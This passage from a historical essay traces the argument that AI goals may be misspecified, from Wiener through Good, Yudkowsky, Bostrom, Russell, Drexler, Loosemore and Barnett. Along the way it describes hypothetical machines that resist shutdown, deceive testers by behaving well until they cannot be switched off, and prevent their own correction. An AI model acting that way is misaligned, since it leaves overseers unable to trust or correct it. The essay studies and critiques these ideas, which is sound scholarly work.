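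He also offered a new explanation for step 2, suggesting that people leave things out of a specification partly because it suits them. If a nuclear war would destroy both sides, generals and missile companies would lose much of their purpose, so they have a motive to assume the damage would be limited. When such people program a war game, he wrote, many of them will ask for the £200 and forget to mention that the son should survive. He offered no evidence about actual war planners, but the suggestion is plausible. It implies that more careful designers would not be enough if they had the wrong incentives.

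Wiener discussed the same problem in U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview published on 24 February 1964, less than a month before he died. He warned that the criterion for winning a war had better be what people really want "and not a formalization of what you want". Otherwise a computer might technically win the war but destroy everything. He had no doubt that people were already considering using learning machines to decide whether to push the button, since such ideas were current, but he named no actual project. When asked whether machines might come to learn more than people, Wiener said they certainly didn't yet and wouldn't for a long time, if ever. He thought the main danger was "intellectual laziness". If people let machines become smarter than they were, he said, it would be suicide and not assassination.

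### Wiener's remedies

Wiener did not want to stop the development of computers, and thought people could not get rid of the knowledge of how to build them. But he did not think people had to use every machine as soon as it became available, and he pointed out that people had held back from using new weapons before. He also suggested several ways to use machines more safely.

One of Wiener's suggestions was to keep a way of taking over from the machine. He said he would hate to ride on the first trial of a car steered by photoelectric devices unless it had a handle that let him take control if he was heading for a tree. This is sensible, but it runs into his own objection from 1960, because manual control only helps if the passenger can react in time.

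A more promising suggestion was to make a human expert part of the system. Wiener's main example was machine translation. A machine that learns to translate needs a standard for good translations, and he did not believe that linguists could write a complete set of rules for one. He considered an indirect test in which one machine would translate a text from English into Danish and a second, independent machine would translate it back. An English speaker would then judge whether the result was equivalent to the original. He regarded passing this test as necessary but not sufficient.

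Wiener preferred to have an expert translator teach a translation machine by setting it exercises, as a schoolteacher would. The machine could also produce several versions of each sentence for the translator to choose from. He thought medical diagnosis needed the same approach even more. A machine could pick out relevant information for the doctor, but it need not complete the diagnosis by itself. He expected that a machine following a fixed policy without a doctor would cause many deaths sooner or later.

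An expert can apply standards that nobody has managed to write down, which helps with step 2, and can reject a bad result before anyone acts on it, which helps with step 5. But the expert slows the machine down, and speed is often the reason for using a machine. The method also requires experts. Wiener noted that nobody had any experience of a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, so there were no experts for the case that worried him most.

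Wiener was doubtful about the "failsafe" devices then in fashion, which are meant to make a system fail harmlessly. For example, a pump that breaks down by emptying itself is better than one that explodes. The technique is useful when engineers already know the danger, but Wiener thought it had very little value against a danger that nobody had recognised. He concluded that failsafes might be necessary but could not be sufficient.

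In the 1964 interview, Wiener suggested using machines to predict what would happen if somebody pushed the nuclear button under many different circumstances, and especially to identify when *not* to push it. Some people wanted machines to determine when to push it, but Wiener wanted a person to make that decision with better information. An advantage of his proposal is that nobody has to define victory for the machine. But he had just explained that no one could completely program a computer for a kind of war that had never happened, and this objection to the war game applies to the machine's predictions too. Still, a mistaken warning not to push the button would usually do much less harm than a mistaken order to push it.

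### The reception in the 1960s

Newspapers covered Wiener's warning, and some described him as a better-educated Samuel Butler. A 1960 newspaper headline, reproduced in Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, reported that IBM experts saw no threat of "electronic brains" taking over. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man" and argued that people should delegate some perplexing problems to machines.

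In *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, the historian Hong (2004) treats the 1960 paper as the symbolic start of a new way of thinking about people and machines. Hong reports that American manufacturers used seven general-purpose digital computers in 1951 and about 7,500 ten years later, so automation was no longer remote. In 1961 the poet Felicia Lamport joked that thinking machines were misbehaving so badly that scientists feared they would "make mincemeat of Wieners". Wiener's book *God and Golem, Inc.* was widely read.

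But much of the debate that Hong describes was about other matters. Critics of automation feared that it would put people out of work and turn the remaining workers into parts of the machinery. The writer Lewis Mumford attacked what he called the "megamachine", a combination of technology and bureaucracy that was escaping human control. He liked to cite the astronaut John Glenn, who took manual control of his spacecraft when the automatic controls began to fail. In the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), an intelligent computer develops a will of its own and enslaves humanity, which is much closer to Butler than to the bottle factory. Hong also writes that Wiener thought the domination by machines in Butler's fiction had become a reality, but Wiener wrote only that it was coming nearer, and he still thought the brain superior in important ways.

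Some people did discuss the difficulty of specification. *Will the Computer Outwit Man?* (Burck, 1964), a *Fortune* article, quotes Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser of MIT, who observed that a person often doesn't know how he recognises patterns, because the basis for his classifications is too complex to specify explicitly. Burck pointed out that a researcher who wants a machine to imitate the person has to specify it anyway. Robert Fano, who directed a large computing project at MIT, took a position closer to Samuel's. He told *U.S. News & World Report* that a computer was like a knife, which could be dangerous in irresponsible hands. The comparison leaves out Wiener's main concern, that a machine might keep acting after its user had stopped directing it.

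### Samuel's comments of 1981

Samuel returned to the subject in 1981, when he sent the mathematician P. R. Masani some comments on Wiener's 1952 paper. He admitted in his letter that he found it very difficult to disagree with Wiener so strongly and still write a satisfactory review. Several drafts of the comments survive. In them, Samuel called the 1952 paper level-headed and contrasted it with Wiener's later "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". In one draft, he wrote that it was ironic that Wiener did not live to see that his fears were "largely unjustified" and that computers had greatly benefited humanity. In another, he complained that people who shared Wiener's view were blaming the computer for human failings.

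Samuel's account of Wiener as a calm thinker who became obsessed in later life is doubtful. Wiener had already written in 1949 that machines would do what people asked and not what they ought to ask, though the article was unpublished and Samuel could hardly have known about it. Samuel's complaint about blame is also odd, since Wiener had said explicitly that the danger came from human stupidity.

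Samuel was more convincing about what had actually happened. By 1981 no learning machine had started a nuclear war, and computers had plainly done much good. This counts against Wiener's more urgent remarks, such as his suggestion that learning machines might soon control nuclear weapons. It is weaker evidence against his main argument, which applied only to machines that act too quickly and irrevocably for people to correct them, because few such machines existed by 1981. Samuel himself noted that the automatic factory was still not fully realised, and that people in the early 1950s had underestimated how hard it was to connect computers to the real world.

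## How later writers extended the argument to machines more intelligent than people

Norbert Wiener worried about machines that act too quickly for people to correct. Later writers added that people might also fail to correct a machine that is better than they are at predicting what will happen. Even a slow machine of this kind could be dangerous, because it could anticipate what its owners would do to stop it.

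### I. J. Good and the machine that designs machines

The British statistician I. J. Good raised this possibility six months before Wiener lectured in Chicago. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), a research report for IBM, Good wrote that once people had a good enough machine, they could have it design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, and people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines. The result might be Utopia or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled it. Good concluded that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people.

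Good described the route in more detail in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). Engineers would first try to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought that going from there to a machine with the potential of a human baby would mainly take more money. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

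Good added that the machines would have to be properly "motivated", and noted that homing missiles already behave as if they have motives. He also saw that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a better one, so he proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. He treated selfishness as an obstacle to progress and did not consider what else a selfish machine might do once it had grown.

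The best-known version is I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo points out that people who quote the passage usually leave out this condition. They also leave out the paper's opening claim, that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

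Good mainly extended step 1. Wiener's examples involve machines that people design but whose behavior they fail to foresee, whereas Good also considered later machines that people would not design themselves. He admitted that he could not guess what principles those machines would use. Any mistake in the first specification could therefore pass to successors that nobody understands.

Good made two large assumptions. His first was that intelligence is what limits the design of better machines. An associate editor of the 1962 volume doubted a similar assumption and added a note that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would make slow progress. His second assumption was that the machine would be docile. A machine that honestly tells people how to control it is already under their control in the most important way. Its designers would have to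 establish that control before it surpassed them, and Good did not explain how. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), he suggested starting an association to deal with the dangers.

### Marvin Minsky on delegating the choice of means

Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, expected people to stop writing programs step by step. They would express what they wanted through gestures and examples, and very intelligent programs would work out their intentions and write the code. He discussed the risks of this in his *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names* (1984). According to a note on the web version, he revised it considerably, so some of its wording may date from after 1984.

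The first risk is that people who delegate a task stop understanding how their wishes will be carried out. Minsky argued that the more methods they leave open to a servant, the greater the risk of accidents. They may realise that the servant has misinterpreted their goals only when it is too late to turn back. This connects steps 1 and 5. One remedy would be to restrict the methods a machine may use, although that gives up some of the benefit of delegating.

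Minsky's second risk is that people deceive themselves by thinking that they know what they want and just can't express it clearly enough. He thought that there is no simple inner self with well-defined wishes, and in the revised text he added that "our goals themselves are ambiguous". Another version with the same date, which Minsky labelled as part of his *Society of Mind*, makes the argument without that sentence.

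This makes step 2 harder to fix. A patient enough designer could in principle write down intentions that people had merely left out, but not intentions that don't exist until a choice forces people to form them. Wiener's expert translator partly avoids this problem because he can judge a sentence when he sees it. But Minsky's point also makes it harder to say when a machine has failed, since its owner may dislike a result that he had no settled view about before he saw it.

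Minsky called the last risk the ultimate one. He wrote that people would be tempted to build programs that make themselves more powerful, partly to gain power and partly to avoid the effort of clarifying their own desires. The slightest careless accident of design would then be enough for the machines to put their own goals ahead of ours. His examples were all from fiction, including HAL, the computer in Arthur C. Clarke's *2001*, and in two of them a machine harms people to protect them. Minsky assumed that a self-improving program would keep and act on a goal that its designers had given it by accident, but he described no mechanism for this.

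### Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagines a mindless device called the Outcome Pump, which contains a small time machine that resets time unless a particular outcome occurs. The user sets the probability of a reset for each outcome, using what Yudkowsky calls a "future function". If a coin landing heads has a 99% chance of causing a reset and tails a 1% chance, the odds change from even to 99 to 1 in favour of tails.

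The user's mother is trapped in a burning building and he is in a wheelchair, so he tries to use the pump to rescue her. His attempts go as follows:

1. He gives the pump a photograph of her and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air.
2. The pump has an Emergency Regret Button, and outcomes in which someone presses it have a very high chance of a reset. As he reaches for it, a burning beam falls on him. He never presses the button, so the pump has met that condition too.
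3. Suppose he had also ruled out explosions. His mother falls out of a second-storey window and breaks her neck.
4. He could write a much longer wish that also rules out crumbling walls, or a rescue worker who carries out her body after the fire. Yudkowsky sees no end to such clauses.

The user wanted his mother to be alive, healthy and not traumatised, but he only asked for her to be further away. He would accept the death of the family dog to save her, but would rather avoid it. Yudkowsky argues that a complete list of such judgements would have to cover every possible way of getting her out. He thinks the shortest full description of someone's values is finite but very long. He concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality", and that the only safe genie is one that already shares the wisher's standards.

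This strengthens step 2, because Wiener had warned only that a purpose might be wrong, while Yudkowsky gives a reason to expect any short description of one to be wrong. People don't notice how much their descriptions leave out because they never consider the plans they would find horrible. For example, if someone asks a neighbour to get his mother out of a fire, neither of them thinks of blowing up the house, although that could also get her out.

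The regret button also improves step 5. The user can object by pressing the button, but once the pump takes the button into account, preventing him from pressing it counts as success. A correction mechanism inside the specification becomes another condition for the search to satisfy, and the search can satisfy it in the wrong way.

Yudkowsky gives one real case of people overlooking a solution they disliked. Some early biologists thought that if natural selection favoured groups with small populations, animals would evolve to restrain their breeding. When researchers selected for small populations in the laboratory, the result was cannibalism, especially of immature females. This supports the search reading of the argument, although, like the pump, it does not involve a machine that foresees anything.

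The explosion is less inevitable than the story suggests, though, because the chance of seeing an outcome depends on its initial likelihood as well as on the future function. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rescue which takes the mother 50 metres away is initially a thousand times as likely as an explosion which throws her 100 metres. If doubling the distance only doubles the chance of avoiding a reset, the rescue is still 500 times as likely as the explosion. The explosion becomes more likely than the rescue only if the chance of avoiding a reset is more than a thousand times as high at 100 metres as at 50.

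So the result requires either a very steep function or a situation in which ordinary rescues are nearly impossible too. Yudkowsky does describe functions that push the outcome as high as possible, and his conclusion is reasonable for those, but it is too strong for wishes in general. With a milder function, a modest wish, such as for the mother to be outside and alive in twenty minutes, would usually bring about an ordinary rescue if one was already likely.

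Yudkowsky added a note in May 2024 saying that the essay is about how complex human values are, and that he never meant it to show that a superintelligent machine could not understand them.

His organisation, then called the Singularity Institute, applied similar reasoning to artificial intelligence. It dismissed the idea of a resentful "robot rebellion" and thought indifference was the more plausible danger, because people need scarce resources to survive and a machine might use those resources for something else. This argument avoids the weakness in Wiener's comparison with slaves, since the machine needs no grievance. But it holds only if the machine's task has no natural stopping point, or at least takes enough resources to threaten people.

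### The story about the tanks

Yudkowsky (2007) also drafted a chapter on artificial intelligence for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, published in 2008. It includes a story in which the US Army wants a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to detect camouflaged tanks. Researchers train it on 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone, and it then classifies another 100 photographs perfectly. But when the Pentagon tries it on its own photographs, the network does no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

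The tank story probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, a collection of the story's many versions on gwern.net, traces them back to the early 1990s and finds no original report. The versions disagree about nearly every detail. In the one told by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who did much to spread the story, the tanks were photographed in sunshine. Others set the story in the Gulf War or say the network detected shadows. Yudkowsky said that he had never found an original source and that the story might not be true.

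The most likely origin of the tank story is a question at a conference. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin told Yudkowsky in 2013 that he had attended a talk about fifty years earlier on training a network to detect tanks. Afterwards, Fredkin suggested that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He did not say that anyone had confirmed this.

Laveen Kanal worked on a real project of that kind, recognising tanks in aerial photographs, at Philco-Ford in 1962 and 1963. He later recalled that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. A related study from 1962 describes a processing step that removed differences in overall brightness, which would have prevented the supposed mistake. Nobody has shown that Fredkin attended a talk about this project, so the reconstruction is partly guesswork, but it is much better supported than the legend.

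Minsky told the tank story as fact in 2011. Just before it, he told a similar old story, but one he had witnessed himself. A friend in Italy had trained a perceptron, an early kind of neural network, to tell the scores of Bach's chorales from those of chorales by music students. Minsky noticed that the two sets had different notes in a bottom corner of the page, and the friend checked and agreed that the machine was using them.

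Even if the tank story were true, it would not support the five-step argument, because it describes faulty learning rather than an omission from a specification. The researchers labelled every photograph correctly, but the network learned the wrong thing from them. The agent that followed a bot to the wrong spheres is another case of faulty learning. Yudkowsky used the tank story in roughly this way, as an example of a program that doesn't do what its makers think it does. In the same chapter, he distinguished this kind of mistake from choosing the wrong target.

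### Unforeseen maxima and perverse instantiation

Yudkowsky's chapter also discusses the computer scientist Bill Hibbard's proposal that machines should learn to recognise human happiness from things like facial expressions, and then find that happiness rewarding. Yudkowsky asks whether such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces.

The later entry *Unforeseen maximum* generalises this example. A designer gives a machine a score, U, to maximise, because the best option he can think of, X, scores highly and is also good for people. But another option, X′, which he has not thought of, scores higher than X on U and is bad. The designer can check every option he has considered and find nothing wrong.

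This combines steps 1, 2 and 4. The omission does no harm while the machine considers only the options its designer did, since U ranks those correctly. It starts to matter once the machine's search is wide enough to reach X′. Good behaviour from a weaker machine is therefore poor evidence of how a stronger one will behave. However, the definition does not show that a bad X′ exists in any particular case, or that a machine could find it and carry it out. An option the designers had not considered can also be good, as AlphaGo's famous move was.

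In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "perverse instantiation" for a related failure, in which a superintelligent machine satisfies the criteria of its goal in a way that violates its programmers' intentions. In his main example, the programmers tell the machine to make people smile, and it paralyses people's facial muscles into constant smiles. If the programmers forbid it to interfere directly with those muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If they instead ask it to make people happy, it implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of people's brains.

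Each patch deals only with the failure that the programmers have just imagined. The first forbids a method but leaves the goal alone, so the machine uses another method to reach the same bad result. The second changes the goal to happiness, which is closer to what the programmers wanted because it is at least part of what smiles were supposed to indicate. But the programmers also wanted people to be happy *about* something, and to go on living their lives.

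Programmers routinely patch ordinary software this way, seeing a failure, fixing it and trying again, and it often works. Bostrom's sequence is alarming because the programmers might not get a second attempt once a superintelligent machine has paralysed everyone's face. He therefore has to assume that the machine has enormous power over people and that nobody noticed the flaw beforehand.

Bostrom's main addition to step 5 is his defence of the second assumption. A machine with the wrong goal would have a reason to behave well during testing, while its makers could still switch it off, because being switched off would prevent it from achieving the goal. Wiener's factory owner could have learned the truth by looking in his warehouse, but on Bostrom's account the machine might arrange for him to see a normal warehouse. Such deception requires a machine that understands its situation and plans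 over a long period, so Bostrom's defence depends entirely on the prediction reading. The Outcome Pump and the laboratory animals provide no evidence for this defence.

### Stuart Russell and the variables left out

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard textbook on artificial intelligence, gave a more ordinary reason for bad results than the strange solutions found by Bostrom's machine. In *Of Myths and Moonshine* (2014), a short comment for the website Edge, he argued that a system optimising a function of many variables, when its objective depends on only some of them, will often set the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those other variables, the solution may be highly undesirable.

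For example, suppose a company tells a program to choose the speed of its delivery vans to minimise delivery times, and says nothing about safety. Every increase in speed saves a little time, so the program chooses the highest speed the vans can reach. This happens because the objective gives no weight to safety, not because the program is seeking danger or has found a clever loophole.

But the program would have no reason to change the colour of the vans, because colour doesn't affect how quickly they arrive. A system pushes an omitted variable to an extreme when changing it helps with something in the objective, even slightly, and nothing else stops the change. Russell said only that this would happen often. How often it happens depends on how closely the things people care about are connected, and on how much the system can change them.

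Russell's account also fills the gap in Wiener's use of "The Monkey's Paw". Even a merely literal-minded machine has a reason to sacrifice the son whenever keeping him alive would take time or resources it could use for the task. This gives step 4 a plausible mechanism that does not involve malice.

Russell developed the argument in *Human Compatible* (2019), where he called it the King Midas problem. In one of his examples, people ask a machine to reverse ocean acidification. It develops a catalyst that works very quickly but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and everyone suffocates. The example assumes that nobody checks the plan or runs a small trial first, which would be extraordinarily careless for a project of that size. Russell proposed building machines that remain uncertain about what people want, so that they have a reason to ask.

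### How much the later writers owed to Wiener

Russell plainly drew on Wiener. *Human Compatible* discusses the 1960 paper and its warning about the purpose put into a machine.

Good seems to have reached his version independently of that paper. His IBM report dates from June 1959, and Wiener gave the lecture that December. Good's notes to the 1962 chapter cite Turing, Minsky and Arthur Samuel's checkers program, but not Wiener. In 1965 he remarked that people made his point about ultraintelligent machines "so seldom outside of science fiction" (reprinted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*), although Wiener had by then published both his paper and *God and Golem, Inc.* Good could still have known Wiener's earlier books.

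Wiener's influence on Minsky is harder to establish. Minsky worked at MIT, as Wiener did, and illustrated the danger of delegation with "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" and "The Monkey's Paw", both of which Wiener had used for the same purpose. Neither version of the afterword mentions Wiener in connection with the stories. "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" alone is weak evidence of influence, since Burck had opened his *Fortune* article with it in 1964 and anyone writing about automation might have thought of it. Minsky's use of both stories makes some influence from Wiener fairly likely, but it could have been indirect.

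Yudkowsky's essay on wishes, which criticizes the Open-Source Wish Project's attempt to write wishes with no loopholes, does not mention Wiener. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), his colleagues at the same institute, also leave Wiener out of their list of earlier writers on what would happen if machines surpassed people, which goes from Turing and Good to Minsky and Yudkowsky. This omission is not very surprising, because their subject was Good's intelligence explosion more than the difficulty of specification. Bostrom had read Yudkowsky closely, having co-edited the book that contains his chapter, and his example of smiling faces is very close to Yudkowsky's.

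The argument therefore developed along at least two lines, one from Good through Yudkowsky to Bostrom and one from Wiener to Russell. Several people thought of it separately, which shows that it is a natural argument but is only weak evidence that it is correct, because they had all grown up with the same stories about genies.

### Does the machine have to be a single-minded maximiser?

Most of these examples feature one machine that pursues one goal as far as it can. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that advanced artificial intelligence need not work this way. He expected it to develop as a large collection of services, each using limited time and resources to do a limited task, such as translating documents or designing circuits. Together, the services could do anything a superintelligent machine could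 do, including the research needed to build better services, without any part of the system having a long-term goal for the world.

Drexler's account is a strong objection to Good's argument in particular. Good assumed that rapid progress in designing machines would require a machine that designs its own successors. Drexler proposed that people could instead automate each part of the research separately and choose what to build with the results. A service that designs circuits has no reason to resist being switched off, since it is supposed to stop when the design is finished. Drexler argued that people could have the benefits of very capable systems without building dangerous agents, though he did not claim that such agents were impossible to build.

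One reply is that a modest goal is not enough to make a system safe. Bostrom considered a machine that must make a million paperclips rather than as many as possible. If it can never be certain that it has counted correctly, it may keep using resources to check. Its designers could tell it to stop once success is likely enough, but an extreme plan would also meet that standard. This shows that a limited goal does not *guarantee* a limited plan, but it doesn't show that the machine would choose an extreme one. If the machine considers ordinary plans first, as a system trained on human examples might, it will usually find one that is good enough. The same is true of the Outcome Pump with a mild future function.

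Another reply is that any system which behaves consistently can be described as maximising something. This is true but unhelpful, because the description also fits systems that nobody expects to take over infrastructure, such as a thermostat, which maximises the time a room spends at 20 degrees.

The better reply is that the five steps require only a search good enough to find solutions its designers overlooked, not a single-minded maximiser, and a service can contain such a search. Bostrom made a similar point about machines that only answer questions or produce designs. If a circuit-design service searches widely and scores designs only on speed and cost, it may propose a fast, cheap circuit that is prone to catch fire. This can happen even though the service has no goals of its own, because its designers left fire safety out of the scoring.

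But the harm is very different, because an engineer can test the circuit before anyone manufactures it, and the service will not try to stop him. Drexler's objection therefore leaves steps 1 to 4 mostly intact but greatly weakens step 5 and the claim that one bad specification could be fatal to everybody. To support these, the writers after Wiener need to assume a machine that acts over long periods, has many means to choose from, and can anticipate attempts to correct it. People might build such a machine anyway, because a system that finishes a long task without asking for approval saves its owner time. Minsky had identified the same temptation, that people would delegate more than was safe in order to avoid the effort of deciding what they wanted.

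## Whether an intelligent machine would know what its designers meant

According to step 3, a machine pursues what its designers specified, not what they intended but left out. This is easy to believe of Samuel's checkers program, which had no information about what anybody intended, but harder to believe of the machines that Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagined. A machine that can overpower humanity has to understand people very well, so it would presumably know that people didn't want their faces paralysed into smiles.

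### The objection

Richard Loosemore, a researcher at Wells College in New York State, thought that this made the scenarios incoherent. His paper *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014) takes its title from a *New Yorker* article about a computer that is supposed to maximise human pleasure and might put everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. In a similar scenario from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a superintelligent machine rewires people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore remarked that most of us would question the sanity of a person who seriously proposed this, and he found it odd to call a machine superintelligent if it proposed the same thing.

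Bill Hibbard had made the same complaint in 2006 about Yudkowsky's scenario of a galaxy filled with tiny smiling faces. He objected that the machine was supposed to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a molecular smiley from a human face. The psychologist Steven Pinker has also raised this objection.

It has three premises:

- (A) A machine could overpower people only if it predicted the world, including people, better than they do.
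- (B) A machine that predicted people this well would know that its designers would object to the drip.
- (C) A machine that knew this would not go ahead with the drip.

Premise A is doubtful for the machines that worried Wiener, which only had to be fast. It does fit the later scenarios, and B then follows naturally. What people mean by their words is a fact about the world, and a machine that badly misread a simple request would probably misread much else and fail long before it became dangerous. Bostrom can hardly deny B, since a machine that hides its plans during testing must already know what its makers would object to.

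### Knowing and caring

Yudkowsky and his colleagues accept A and B but reject C. They usually summarize their reply by saying that the genie knows what you meant but doesn't care. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) quotes an explanation by Rob Bensinger of MIRI. He says that programmers write the machine's goal at the outset, when they don't fully understand human values, so their imperfect understanding continues to determine what the machine does even after it understands those values better than they did.

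The programmers might try to avoid this by telling the machine to replace its first goal with a better one once it is clever enough to know what "better" means. Bensinger answered that they would have to code this instruction too, before the machine could understand what they meant by it. They would have to specify criteria for the better goal, and those criteria could be wrong.

A machine could know what its designers meant and not care. Suppose its designers reward it for the level of dopamine in people's brains, and that putting people on a dopamine drip scores 95 while a flourishing society scores 60. The machine then learns that its designers would be horrified by the drip. This may affect how it installs the drips, but it doesn't change either score.

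MIRI's 2017 research agenda, which Barnett also quotes, notes as an analogy that people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction do not suddenly find contraception abhorrent. Understanding the process that shaped you need not change what you want. However, a machine's developers can watch what it does and retrain it, which natural selection cannot do with people who use contraceptives.

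### Loosemore's Doctrine of Logical Infallibility

Loosemore expected this reply and thought its defenders had to assume an absurd kind of machine, one that follows what he called the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility" and never reconsiders a conclusion, whatever the evidence against it. Yet any intelligent machine would know that its abstract concepts have unclear boundaries, that its probabilities contain errors, that it has to cut its searches short, and that its engineers may have made mistakes. According to Loosemore, the scenario works only if the machine replies "I don't care" when its programmers tell it that the drip plan is the result of a design error. He thought that no coherent system could say this while knowing how fallible it was.

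One of his targets was Muehlhauser and Helm's "Golem Genie", a hypothetical machine that has enormous power and recognises only precise specifications. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), they used it to argue that people would have to give a machine the right goals before it outgrew human control, and that this would be difficult because human values are complex.

Loosemore conflates two kinds of mistake. A machine can be mistaken in its beliefs, for example about whether the drip raises dopamine. Its goal can also be a mistake from its designers' point of view. The designers' protests are good evidence that they chose the wrong goal, but they aren't evidence about what the drip does to dopamine. The machine could, without contradiction, treat all its beliefs as fallible and still choose the drip, because the drip would remain its best guess at how to get the highest score.

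But his argument works for a machine that is given its goal in words, such as "make people happy", and has to work out what "happy" covers. It cannot be certain that a person on a drip counts. If the designers say that this isn't what they meant, that is evidence about what "happy" covers, and a machine that ignored it would be reasoning badly.

The dispute is about how designers give the machine its goal. Premise C fails if they fix the goal as a formula or a reward before the machine understands anything, but it might be true if they can state the goal by referring to the machine's own understanding of what they mean.

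Loosemore also proposed adding "checking code", which would compare the machine's plans with its programmers' stated intentions. Yudkowsky had called this an extremely good idea, but pointed out that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might do best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asked why a machine that is supposed to check before acting would rewire anyone without checking first. This is a fair point, since a rule about the order of actions is different from a quantity to maximise. However, asking a question is also an action, and the machine chooses how to describe its plan, so the rule would need to cover misleading descriptions too. The regret button on Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump shows how a search can satisfy a safeguard without serving its purpose.

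### The kind of machine people built

Loosemore thought that his opponents were picturing only one kind of artificial intelligence, which he called "Canonical Logical AI". Such a machine combines symbols with clear meanings into statements and works out which action best satisfies an explicitly stated goal. He preferred systems made of many simple parts that adjust to one another until they satisfy a large number of weak constraints. The goals of such a system would be spread throughout it, so no single badly written line could ruin the whole system. He noted that nobody had ever built a logical machine with human-level general intelligence, whereas the roughly seven billion people alive were all examples of the other kind.

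Loosemore was largely right about the architecture. Modern language models are neural networks, and their developers do not write down what each part means. But his seven billion human examples give little support to premise C, since people often do things that they know others would object to. His prediction that even the worst-designed logical machine would rewrite itself into the safer kind is even weaker. The machine would need a reason to make that change based on its existing goal, and the dopamine drip serves that goal.

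In a later essay, *Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?*, Loosemore complained that whenever he offered an easy fix for one of these scenarios, its defenders switched to a machine controlled by reinforcement learning. He dismissed such machines as fictional because the computing power they needed would grow exponentially with the difficulty of the task. He wrote that learning to play Go took tens of thousands of processor cores, and that learning to cook a meal would take all the computing power in the local galactic cluster.

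This has not held up well. Developers now routinely use reinforcement learning to train language models to write software and solve mathematical problems. Loosemore could correctly reply that these models have already learned a great deal from text, so they don't have to discover everything by trial and error. But a modern system combines the two pictures, because it acquires a broad understanding of people from text and then its developers adjust its behaviour with a score. Bensinger's argument did not allow for the understanding to come before much of the goal-setting, but the score can still leave out some of what the developers want.

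### Barnett's argument from GPT-4

Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, should make Yudkowsky, Bensinger and their colleague Nate Soares more optimistic. His argument concerned what MIRI called the *value identification problem*, which is how to specify for a machine which outcomes are good and which are bad. He asked readers not to take his post as accusing the three of having thought that machines would fail to understand human values.

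Barnett explained that a machine might understand human values perfectly and still be useless as a guide to them, because it might lie or say nothing. But GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to ethical questions, and it generally did what people meant rather than what they literally said. He expected that developers would soon be able to ask a successor whether an outcome was good or bad, and use its answers as an adequate "human value function", meaning one about as good as ordinary human judgement. He granted that this would not make any machine *care* about the answers, but it would give designers something worth putting into one.

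Much of the argument that followed was about what MIRI had said before. Barnett cited a 2016 paper in which Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task." Barnett also cited a 2017 talk in which Soares discussed the Disney film *Fantasia*, where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of artificial intelligence go. The first difficulty he identified was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about, which is step 2.

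Barnett guessed that MIRI had expected machines to understand language only just before they surpassed people, when it would be too late to make use of the ability. Some evidence supports this. In 2010 Yudkowsky approvingly quoted a remark that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Bensinger has since acknowledged that neither he nor Yudkowsky expected machines to be so good at language so early.

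MIRI's side replied that the hard part had always been making a machine care. Soares recalled people arguing that of course a machine could read Wikipedia, observe some humans and work out what they valued. The 2017 agenda supports his account, since it states that building systems smart enough to figure out the intended goals is not sufficient. In a 2024 note on his essay about wishes, Yudkowsky made a similar claim about what he had meant.

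Both accounts of the history are mostly right, because MIRI had described two difficulties. The agenda also called it implausible, if not impossible, to write out people's full intentions in a form that a machine could read, even for simple tasks. It suggested that machines should learn values from data, as programs learn to recognise cats. Language models have since learned a good deal about human values from text, apparently with less trouble than MIRI expected. This is evidence that conveying human values to a machine was less difficult than it looked, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a more capable system would act on what it had learned.

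### Using a model's judgement as the goal

Barnett considered the objection that a value function with human-level moral judgement may not be good enough to prevent a catastrophe. He rejected it because he thought the standard was unreasonable and because Yudkowsky had not set that standard in his essay on wishes, which was about the judgements that an ordinary person's brain already contains.

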